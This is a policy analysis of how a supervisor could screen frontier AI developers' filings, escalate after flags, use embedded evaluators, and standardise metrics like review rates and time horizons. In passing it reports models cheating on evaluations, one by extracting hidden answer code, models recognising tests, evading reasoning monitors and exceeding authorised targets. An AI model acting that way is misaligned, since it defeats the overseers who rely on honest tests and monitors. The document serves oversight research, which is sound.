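Tests that compare a company with its own history can miss a steady rise. Suppose a company's autonomous share rises by three points every quarter, from 10% to 31% over eight filings, and reaches 34% in the ninth. The first eight filings have an average of 20.5% and a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so the ninth is 1.84 standard deviations above the average and would not trigger a two-deviation rule. A steady rise of one point a quarter, or of ten, gives the same result, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rate of increase. A company could therefore automate nearly all its research without ever being flagged by this rule. A fixed limit that flags any share above 40% would catch the rise in the example three quarters later, at 43%.

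Eight quarters are also a short record. If a figure varies only by chance and follows a bell curve, a new value will fall more than two standard deviations from the average of the previous eight about 10% of the time, twice the 5% that the rule seems to imply.

Random examinations rarely find trouble directly. If the supervisor examined four of the 16.6 unflagged filings at random each year, it would find about a quarter of the 0.4 troubled ones, or one every ten years. Random examinations are mainly useful for showing how often the screen misses trouble, which a supervisor that examined only flagged companies would never learn. They also give a company that has kept every figure just inside its limit a reason to worry.

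With only five companies, the supervisor does not have to choose among them as the FDIC does. It could examine all of them every year, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends from the outset, and use the screen to decide when to visit and what to look at first. It could also pick one subject at random for each visit, such as the number of people with restricted access, so that no company could prepare only the figures near a limit. A sensible start would be five or six indicators with fixed limits, two or three pairs chosen in advance, and a note showing the analyst how each company's figures compare with its own history.

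Records of what happened after each flag would help supervisors gradually improve the guesses. An analyst could close each case under one of four codes: real problem, harmless explanation, reporting error or unresolved. Someone else should check a sample of the codes, since FDIC staff entered nearly half of one set of follow-up codes incorrectly. Changing limits only once a year would stop a company from persuading supervisors to loosen or drop a limit in the same quarter the company crossed it.

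### After a flag

Company A's combined score would justify a question and, at first, little more. The supervisor could then go further in stages:

| Step | What the supervisor could ask of Company A | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A written explanation within five working days | The answer is vague or conflicts with the filing |
| Data request | Weekly review rates for each type of work, and the agents' current permissions | The unchecked outputs include changes to training code or safeguards |
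| For-cause examination | Logs, interviews with reviewers, and a fresh check of sample outputs | Examiners find serious defects or false figures |
| Restriction | No agent may change training code without a human's approval | |

The case might end once the company answers the analyst's question. If the extra 100,000 outputs were routine edits to internal documents, the analyst would record the explanation as harmless and ask the company to report such edits separately in future.

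If the 252,000 unchecked outputs included changes to training code, examiners could review a random sample of 300. If they found serious defects in nine (3%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 5.6%, implying that between about 4,000 and 14,000 seriously defective outputs were already in use. The supervisor would then have direct evidence about the outputs instead of relying on a score built from two averages.

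A for-cause examination responds to a specific suspicion rather than following a schedule. In the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, one can be prompted by a safety incident report, a whistleblower's disclosure, a quarterly filing that raises questions, or a marked difference between two examiners' assessments of the same company. The findings could lead to stricter reporting duties for the company, count as evidence on whether it followed its own safety framework, and influence the next round of federal standards.

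The nonprofit's fictional account of a year at a supervised company shows how a restriction might come about. The company must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Government evaluators test a version without its safety training and get much further on cyberattack tasks than the company's staff had, far enough to cross a threshold in the company's own framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to reply with a plan. Internal use stops in the meantime because the company's framework requires it at that threshold. The dispute lasts a few weeks and never becomes public.

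An advantage of this arrangement is that a company can hardly call a rule arbitrary if it wrote the rule itself. But a company that expects a regulator to enforce its thresholds has a reason to set them high. To address this, the blueprint proposes minimum federal standards for every framework, though people would then argue over who writes those standards and how quickly they can change.

Current American law gives supervisors few powers between receiving a report and going to court. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot require a developer to answer even a first question. In November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whatever the merits of the suit, a supervisor with the two steps between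 a report and a lawsuit could have asked about the incidents as they accumulated.

### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders see some of the information an examiner would want. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Altman promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

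The two companies have since acted differently. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team such access. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of material, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

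METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Their tasks are much narrower:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
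| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | A six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

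The details of the Apollo and Transluce projects come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The details of the other two projects come from ITPro.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least learn what it could not examine.

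Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly concludes that the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

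Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would make it even harder to compare companies, which is already hard with five. METR now appears on both companies' lists.

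METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what deep access can add. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

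Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this review was separate from the embedded programme. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. A supervisor entitled to see the unredacted version would not have that difficulty.

Embedded evaluators could do much of the work of a for-cause examination, such as checking whether a reported review rate is accurate. But they have no duty to investigate a supervisor's flag, and in OpenAI's case the company agreed on the scope of their work before any flag existed. If Transluce is reviewing alignment tests when a warning like Company A's appears, that task doesn't allow it to count unreviewed code. The developer also chose its evaluators and can decline to renew their pilots. Evaluators can embarrass a company into changing course, but an examiner under the blueprint could trigger a penalty or a halt.

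### Automatic triggers and discretion

The argument for automatic triggers is that people are slow to act on warnings. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, kept gathering evidence when they should have escalated. An official who proposes stopping a popular product faces immediate consequences if the warning is false, whereas the harm from waiting may never come, or may come under a successor. An automatic rule removes the temptation to wait. It also applies to all companies alike, and they know in advance what will happen.

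*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends explicit triggers tied to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would make governments rethink plans that assume slow progress, but would not restrict any company. That modest use suits the quality of the available measures.

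On the figures above, with 20 filings a year and a 10% false-alarm rate, a trigger that restricted companies automatically would halt a harmless developer 1.8 times a year on average. Developers would also have a strong reason to keep each reported figure just inside its limit, perhaps by splitting a project or relabelling its compute. Politicians would soon press the supervisor to loosen limits that kept stopping harmless companies, and the looser limits would then miss risky deployments.

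But if analysts have full discretion to close any case without giving a reason, a supervisor that has grown friendly with a company can ignore its exceptions for years and leave no record of doing so.

How much to automate should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A harmless company can answer a question in a few hours, so every exception should trigger one automatically. An analyst who closes a case should have to record why, and a case still open after 30 days should automatically go to a more senior official. The decision to examine or restrict should stay with people, who can weigh evidence that no indicator covers.

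The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would automate more than this. If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they settled the dispute. This would give examiners great leverage over the company. In the nonprofit's scenario, the company may also proceed automatically if evaluators find nothing within 30 days, unless they have requested more time for cause. The deadline is a useful limit on delay, but it could let a company release a dangerous model if the evaluators had too few staff to find the danger in time.

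### Risks that develop in days

With quarterly data, a problem that starts on a random day begins an average of 45 days before the quarter ends. If companies then have 15 days to file, the supervisor sees it after about 60 days. Monthly filing with the same deadline would cut the delay to about 30 days, which is still much longer than the three days the break-in at Hugging Face took.

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI became transformative in the late 2020s. They want monitoring that follows several leading indicators in real time and can both extrapolate trends and detect sudden jumps. For a supervisor, that could mean a daily feed from each developer's own monitoring systems.

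Collecting figures more often produces more false alarms. Six indicators from five companies, reported daily, require about 11,000 comparisons a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, analysts would have to deal with about 550 false alarms a year. The supervisor would have to cut the rate to 0.1% to reduce that to about 11.

Daily counts are also small. Company A's 84 unauthorised actions in a quarter come to fewer than one a day, so a day with two would be almost no evidence of an increase, even if the true rate had doubled. Over a week, a doubling would raise the expected count from about 6.5 to 13, which an analyst would have a fair chance of noticing. Weekly figures for two or three indicators, such as unauthorised actions and the share of agent work that the company monitors, would probably be worth the trouble, but weekly figures for every indicator would not be.

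Events that unfold within a week need event reports, which a company can file only after someone there notices the event. The Hugging Face break-in lasted less than the four business days that the blueprint allows for reporting a material change. Outside tests shortly before a release would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development, when outsiders usually had no access.

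For dangers this fast, the developer has to be able to stop its own agents, and a supervisor can check whether it can before anything goes wrong. The supervisor could use a quarterly form to ask what share of agent-hours ran under a monitor that can pause a session, and how long staff took to halt every agent in the last drill. If halting them took two days, a three-day break-in would be mostly over before the agents stopped.

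## Why the lack of standard metrics limits supervision

The screening of Company A's filing depended on the human review rate being measured the same way every quarter and at all five developers. At present, each developer would decide for itself what counts as a review. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on an intelligence explosion, find that even the figures companies volunteer are incomplete and uneven.

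### What a standard metric has to fix

A metric is standard if two companies that did the same things would report the same number. The table shows what a supervisor would have to decide to standardize one metric, the share of AI agents' code changes that a human reviewed.

| Element | What the definition must settle | What screening loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Whether clicking "approve" counts as a review | A company can raise its rate by reviewing carelessly |
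| Unit | Changes, files or lines of code | One company's 40% may cover far more code than another's |
| Denominator | All the changes that agents proposed, or only those that went into use | Two companies with identical oversight report different rates |
| Population | Which agents, teams and code the figure covers | Routine edits can hide unreviewed changes to safeguards |
| Period | The dates covered, and whether a late review counts | Reviews move between quarters and create false trends |
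| Procedure | A log of every review, or a survey of staff | A switch from one to the other looks like a change in oversight |
| Stated error | The range within which the true figure probably lies | The analyst cannot tell a real drop from chance |

The choice of denominator alone can double a reported rate. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes, the company uses 5,000 of them, and humans review 4,000 of those 5,000. The review rate is 40% if the company counts all proposed changes, or 80% if it counts only the changes it uses.

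The stated error matters just as much for Company A, whose review rate fell from an average of 44% to 37%. If it had estimated the 37% from a random sample of 100 outputs, the 95% interval would run from about 28% to 47%, so there might have been no drop. With a sample of 10,000, the interval would be 36% to 38%.

The choice of unit can greatly change a reported figure. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the share of their internal inference used by models that do privileged tasks, "measured in FLOPs, GPU-hours, or tokens". Suppose those models produce 10 billion tokens, other models produce 90 billion, and the privileged models need ten times as much computation per token. Their share is 10% in tokens and 53% in FLOPs. Charnock and colleagues would also average the figure over the month before publication, so a quarterly report would leave out a burst of activity in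 the first two months.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR gives a model software tasks that people have also done and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long each task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

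When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

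| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

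A supervisor could settle the definition by requiring METR's usual method, but that would not make the number precise. If the supervisor had set a limit of 24 hours, the estimate of 11.3 hours would be well below it, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours would extend above it. The interval is wide because METR has too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

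The human times used for comparison are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) explains in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. Including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

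This suggests that a supervisor could use time horizons to follow a trend, but should not treat a particular number of hours as a limit. Changing the test can break even the trend. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% although the model was the same. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR recalculated its older results so that readers could compare them with the new ones. A supervisor would have to require the same recalculation whenever a definition changed.

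METR's series also has no fixed schedule. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR, because its staff is limited, may publish some results long after a model's release and skip other models entirely. Those gaps are tolerable in research, but a quarterly screen would need someone with a duty to supply the missing results.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test.

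In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The gap between them appears at every setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
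|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, it scored lower on the low reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off. A developer asked only for "the ARC-AGI-3 score" could truthfully report any of these eight figures.

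TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports in September, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. By that comparison, Astra's score is almost 13 times as high. When both models use the Standard harness, it is eight times as high, which is still a very large gain.

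OpenAI had pointed out the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its objection is reasonable, since customers use models with such features switched on. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the tools its own developer built for it. It now publishes results from both, clearly labelled.

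A supervisor should have models tested under identical conditions so that it can compare companies. To judge danger, it should also have each model tested with the developer's best software setup, because an agent inside the company will have that setup.

### Code that AI writes and research that it leads

Developers have published several figures on how much of their work AI now does. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the share of new code at Google that AI generates. The two Anthropic figures below appear in the intelligence-explosion paper by Chan and colleagues.

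| Figure | What it counts | Divided by | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 50% | Code that AI generated | All new code | How much people checked or rewrote |
| Anthropic: over 80% in May 2026 | AI-written code that the company approved | All approved code | Rejected code, and work other than coding |
| Anthropic: 26% in August 2026 | Work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | All AI R&D work | AI's help with work that people led |

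A hypothetical company could truthfully report all three kinds of figure. In a month, its AI agents write 150,000 lines of code and its staff write 50,000, so AI generates 75% of new code. The company approves 50,000 of the agents' lines and 40,000 of the staff's, so AI wrote 56% of approved code. AI also leads four of the company's 40 research projects, or 10%. If this company reported its 75% of new code and a rival reported that AI led 10% of its research projects, an analyst could not tell from those figures which company had automated more.

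The choice of metric could also determine whether a warning is triggered. RAND proposes that governments rethink their plans when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic passed 50% measured by approved code, but in August it had reached only about half that level measured by work that AI leads.

"Leads" is the harder of the two to standardise, because someone has to judge how much of the direction came from a person. According to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic had its own models make those ratings. A company that used stricter raters would report a lower share for the same work. OpenAI and Google have also described internal use without numbers, saying staff use AI in practically all parts of the company or in almost all coding and design work.

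Anthropic's speed of progress is even harder to measure. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators.

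METR later estimated 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, from scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure came from informal polls and interviews and describes people's own work, so it doesn't measure how fast the company's models improve.

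In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks, based on public evidence, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the private material. Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because it includes values above and below two. A supervisor could base its response on the interval instead, asking questions once the upper end passes two and considering restrictions only once the lower end does.

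Some doubt remains even with better access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis does not settle how much came from AI. A standard definition of the speed-up would therefore need a rule for attributing it to different causes, and there is no agreed rule.

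### A shared definition can still measure the wrong thing

A metric could be a poor guide to risk even if companies agreed on every element of it and reported it faithfully. Ramez Naam argues this about time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

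Part of that gap arises because METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmarks three to four times too high. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. In real work, the success rate can stay flat while models improve if staff give better models messier tasks of the same length. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast of what agents will do inside a company, but it does not show that their abilities are small.

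METR's newer tests point to the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A supervisor who wants to know whether AI can take over research needs to know about this kind of judgement, but the tasks that are easiest to score automatically require the least of it.

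Averages and standard deviations make sense only on a scale whose steps are all the same size, such as Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, that among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A two-deviation rule that treated them as equal would exaggerate the first increase or miss the importance of the second. For ability scores, a supervisor would do better to record which tasks a model can now complete.

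### Measures that expire

Even a valid measure may not stay useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Questions also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and says that these are as high as the tests can measure. A much more capable successor would get almost the same scores, so screening for jumps in scores would not detect the improvement.

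Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, every 90 days or after each major update of an internal model. They add in a footnote that the test may be approaching saturation. Its scores might no longer distinguish between good models by the time a regulator added it to a reporting form.

Tests of behaviour can also become less reliable over time, because a model may recognise them. Suppose a model and its successor both break a rule in 10% of tasks they believe are real, and never when they suspect a test. If the first model recognises 20% of the tests, it will break the rule in 8% of them. If the successor recognises 80%, its measured rate will be only 2%, though the two models would behave identically on real tasks.

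*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes a comparison by the start-up Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of gaming its tasks, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The signs of evaluation awareness and the improved ability to evade monitors make this otherwise welcome result difficult to interpret.

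Gray Swan's tracker provides much of a shared definition, because one outside organisation scores models from many developers on the same 17 indicators. But readers cannot tell from the published rates alone whether GPT-6.2 Astra recognised these scenarios.

The same doubt applies to a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The supervisor would also want the number of runs, since zero cases in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and zero in 5,000 with a rate of up to only 0.06%. More runs would not help if the model detected that it was being tested.

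A supervisor could not set a simple limit on the rate of misbehaviour in tests, because a suspiciously low rate would call for questions as well as a high one. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitors had evidently been able to catch it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

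### Who is writing standards

In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, initially in chemistry and biology. A developer that follows it describes the threat that a test concerns, how it built and graded the test, how it set up the model, the results and their uncertainty, how people performed, and what it concluded. Developers can use STREAM to write public model reports, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report is complete. If ARC-AGI-3 scores came with this information, readers could tell which of the two harnesses produced each score. But developers choose their own tests under STREAM, so two companies can follow it fully and still report results that aren't comparable.

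The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Its voluntary draft guidance of January 2026 covers automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to analysing and reporting the results. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let the Center attack non-public versions of their safeguards. Its expertise and practical experience make it well placed to define standard metrics, but it cannot require anyone to use them.

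Europe has that power but has used it for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than for frontier models. At the Commission's request, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for high-risk systems through a joint committee to support the AI Act. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard the EU has formally adopted, which gives companies a strong reason to follow one. Frontier developers use the Code of Practice, which calls for a description of how a model has been used in development but does not define a figure for that use.

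The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes technical reports on how its members assess capabilities and manage risks. The reports help companies use the same vocabulary, but the members decide how quickly this happens. Sarma and colleagues describe the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which each laboratory may hesitate to develop or share measures of automation because rivals or regulators could use them against it. They suggest industry commitments or government-brokered agreements.

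All of this work focuses on tests and risk management. It would help with measuring capability scores and estimating their error, but a supervisor would still have to write its own definitions of a human review, an agent-hour and work that AI "leads".

Some developers' metrics have converged through imitation, without a standards body. In September OpenAI published monthly success rates for its AI systems on internal tasks of different lengths, and Google followed with a very similar chart for a single period, according to Naam. OpenAI then released a longer series with a revised method. This is a better start than most formal efforts have made, but either company could stop publishing at any time.

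### Waiting for better metrics, or learning from poor ones

The argument for waiting is that a bad metric can do more harm than none. Officials may trust it because it looks exact, and companies will try to improve whatever it measures. If the review rate counts clicks, for example, staff will click without reviewing anything. Early figures also cost money to produce, and a supervisor that changes its reporting form every year may end up with several data series that are too short to be useful.

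Those who favour collecting data now reply that nobody can reconstruct a baseline later. The FDIC could identify which ratios predicted trouble only because banks had already reported them for years. Chan and colleagues want companies to begin with the easier metrics, such as compute distribution and permission lists, while outside organisations develop surveys and tools for tracking time. Sarma and colleagues would rather compare several imperfect signals than search for one definitive measure.

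Some important questions need data that only companies have, such as the size of the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI did all AI research, progress would speed up for as long as *r* stayed above 1, and would fade if *r* was below 1 because good ideas would get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grew. Chan and colleagues report central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. To improve these estimates, researchers need to know how companies divide their R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do the research. A supervisor that waited for a perfect measure of automation would not collect those records in the meantime.

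OpenAI's task data support starting before definitions are agreed. Publication drew attention to ambiguous tasks and broken tools, OpenAI revised its method, and critics could estimate how much the problems mattered. Discussing definitions in advance would probably not have revealed those faults.

The objection that early figures may be unreliable is a reason to limit how officials use them. For the first year or two, officials should respond to an unusual value only by asking about it. The supervisor could mark each figure as provisional and drop those that never helped an analyst.

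The more serious danger is writing a poor measure into law. Suppose a law passed in January 2025 had required an examination whenever AI wrote more than half of a company's approved code. AI's share at Anthropic was then in the low single digits, so the limit would have seemed cautious. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. Anthropic would have crossed the limit once and stayed above it, and regulators would not have learned from this whether people still checked the code. A company could also have stayed under the limit by having staff retype or lightly edit what its agents wrote.

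The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation reduces this danger by leaving measurement rules to the regulator. Each definition could also lapse after two years, the usual life of a benchmark, unless the supervisor renewed it. When a definition changed, companies could report under both the old and new versions for two quarters. Without that overlap, a change like METR's new task suite would make an unchanged model appear to improve by 55%.

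Giving supervisors discretion over definitions also has a drawback, because companies will lobby them for lenient ones. Publishing each definition and the reasons for any change would make it easier to notice when a supervisor had quietly loosened a definition.

### What could be standard now

The best candidates are things a company already records and can count without judging a model's abilities or intentions.

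| Indicator | Could it be standard now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours by activity | Yes | Companies log computing jobs; the supervisor must decide how to classify mixed work |
| Number and length of internal deployments, and people with access | Yes | Companies can count them from access records |
| Share of agent-hours under a monitor that can pause a session | Yes | Logs can show when a monitor was running, though not how well it worked |
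| Days from an event to its discovery and to each notice | Yes | It needs only dates, once the form asks for them |
| Share of agents' changes that a human reviewed | Yes, with review time beside it | The supervisor can define a review, but the rate alone rewards haste |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | After a trial | Companies must agree on what counts, and their detection rates differ |
| Share of research that AI leads | After a trial | Raters have to judge who directed the work |
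| Scores on capability tests | Only the reporting format | The harness can be fixed, but the tests soon expire |
| How much AI speeds up a company's research | No | Nobody has an agreed way to separate AI's contribution from other causes |
| A model's tendency to misbehave | No | The model may recognise the test |

A supervisor could run the trial for "leads" cheaply by writing 100 short descriptions of invented research projects, with different divisions of work between people and AI, and asking all five companies to rate them. No company would have to reveal a real project. If the companies agreed on 90 or more, their quarterly shares would probably be comparable. If they agreed on only 60, the supervisor could look at the descriptions they disagreed on, rewrite the definition and try again.

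## Checking reports and protecting their contents

Even with an agreed definition of a human review, a supervisor could receive a misleading review rate. Suppose a company's AI agents make 20,000 code changes in a quarter and staff properly review 8,000 of them, a true rate of 40%. The company could end up reporting a higher rate in four ways:

| Type of misreporting | What the company does | Reported rate |
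|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Its software counts 1,000 reviews twice because reviewers reopened the page | 45% |
| Selective reporting | It reports on product code (6,000 of 10,000 changes reviewed) and leaves out training code (2,000 of 10,000) | 60% |
| False reporting | It claims 12,000 reviews | 60% |
| Gaming | Staff glance at another 4,000 changes and click "approve" | 60% |

A company can game the indicator without making false statements, so a penalty for false statements would not deter it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger as Goodhart's law: once a metric becomes a compliance target, people improve the metric and neglect what it is meant to measure. A company can also game the indicator by shrinking the denominator. If the agents merged the 12,000 unreviewed changes into 3,000 large ones, the rate would rise to 73% with no additional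 reviews.

An examiner could detect shallow reviews by planting known faults in changes that await review, then removing any that the reviewers miss. Suppose that when reviewers check 40% of changes, they catch 80% of the planted faults in them, but when they check 60%, they catch only 35%. If faults are spread evenly, the share of all faults caught falls from 32% to 21%, even though the reported review rate rises by half. The company must not know which faults the examiner planted, or staff could look for those and approve other changes without checking them properly.

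### Arithmetic

The easiest check is whether the numbers in a filing are consistent. If a company reports 12,000 reviews averaging 30 minutes each, the reviews should have taken 6,000 hours. If it also reports twelve reviewers who each worked 450 hours in the quarter, they worked only 5,400 hours in total, so at least one figure is wrong.

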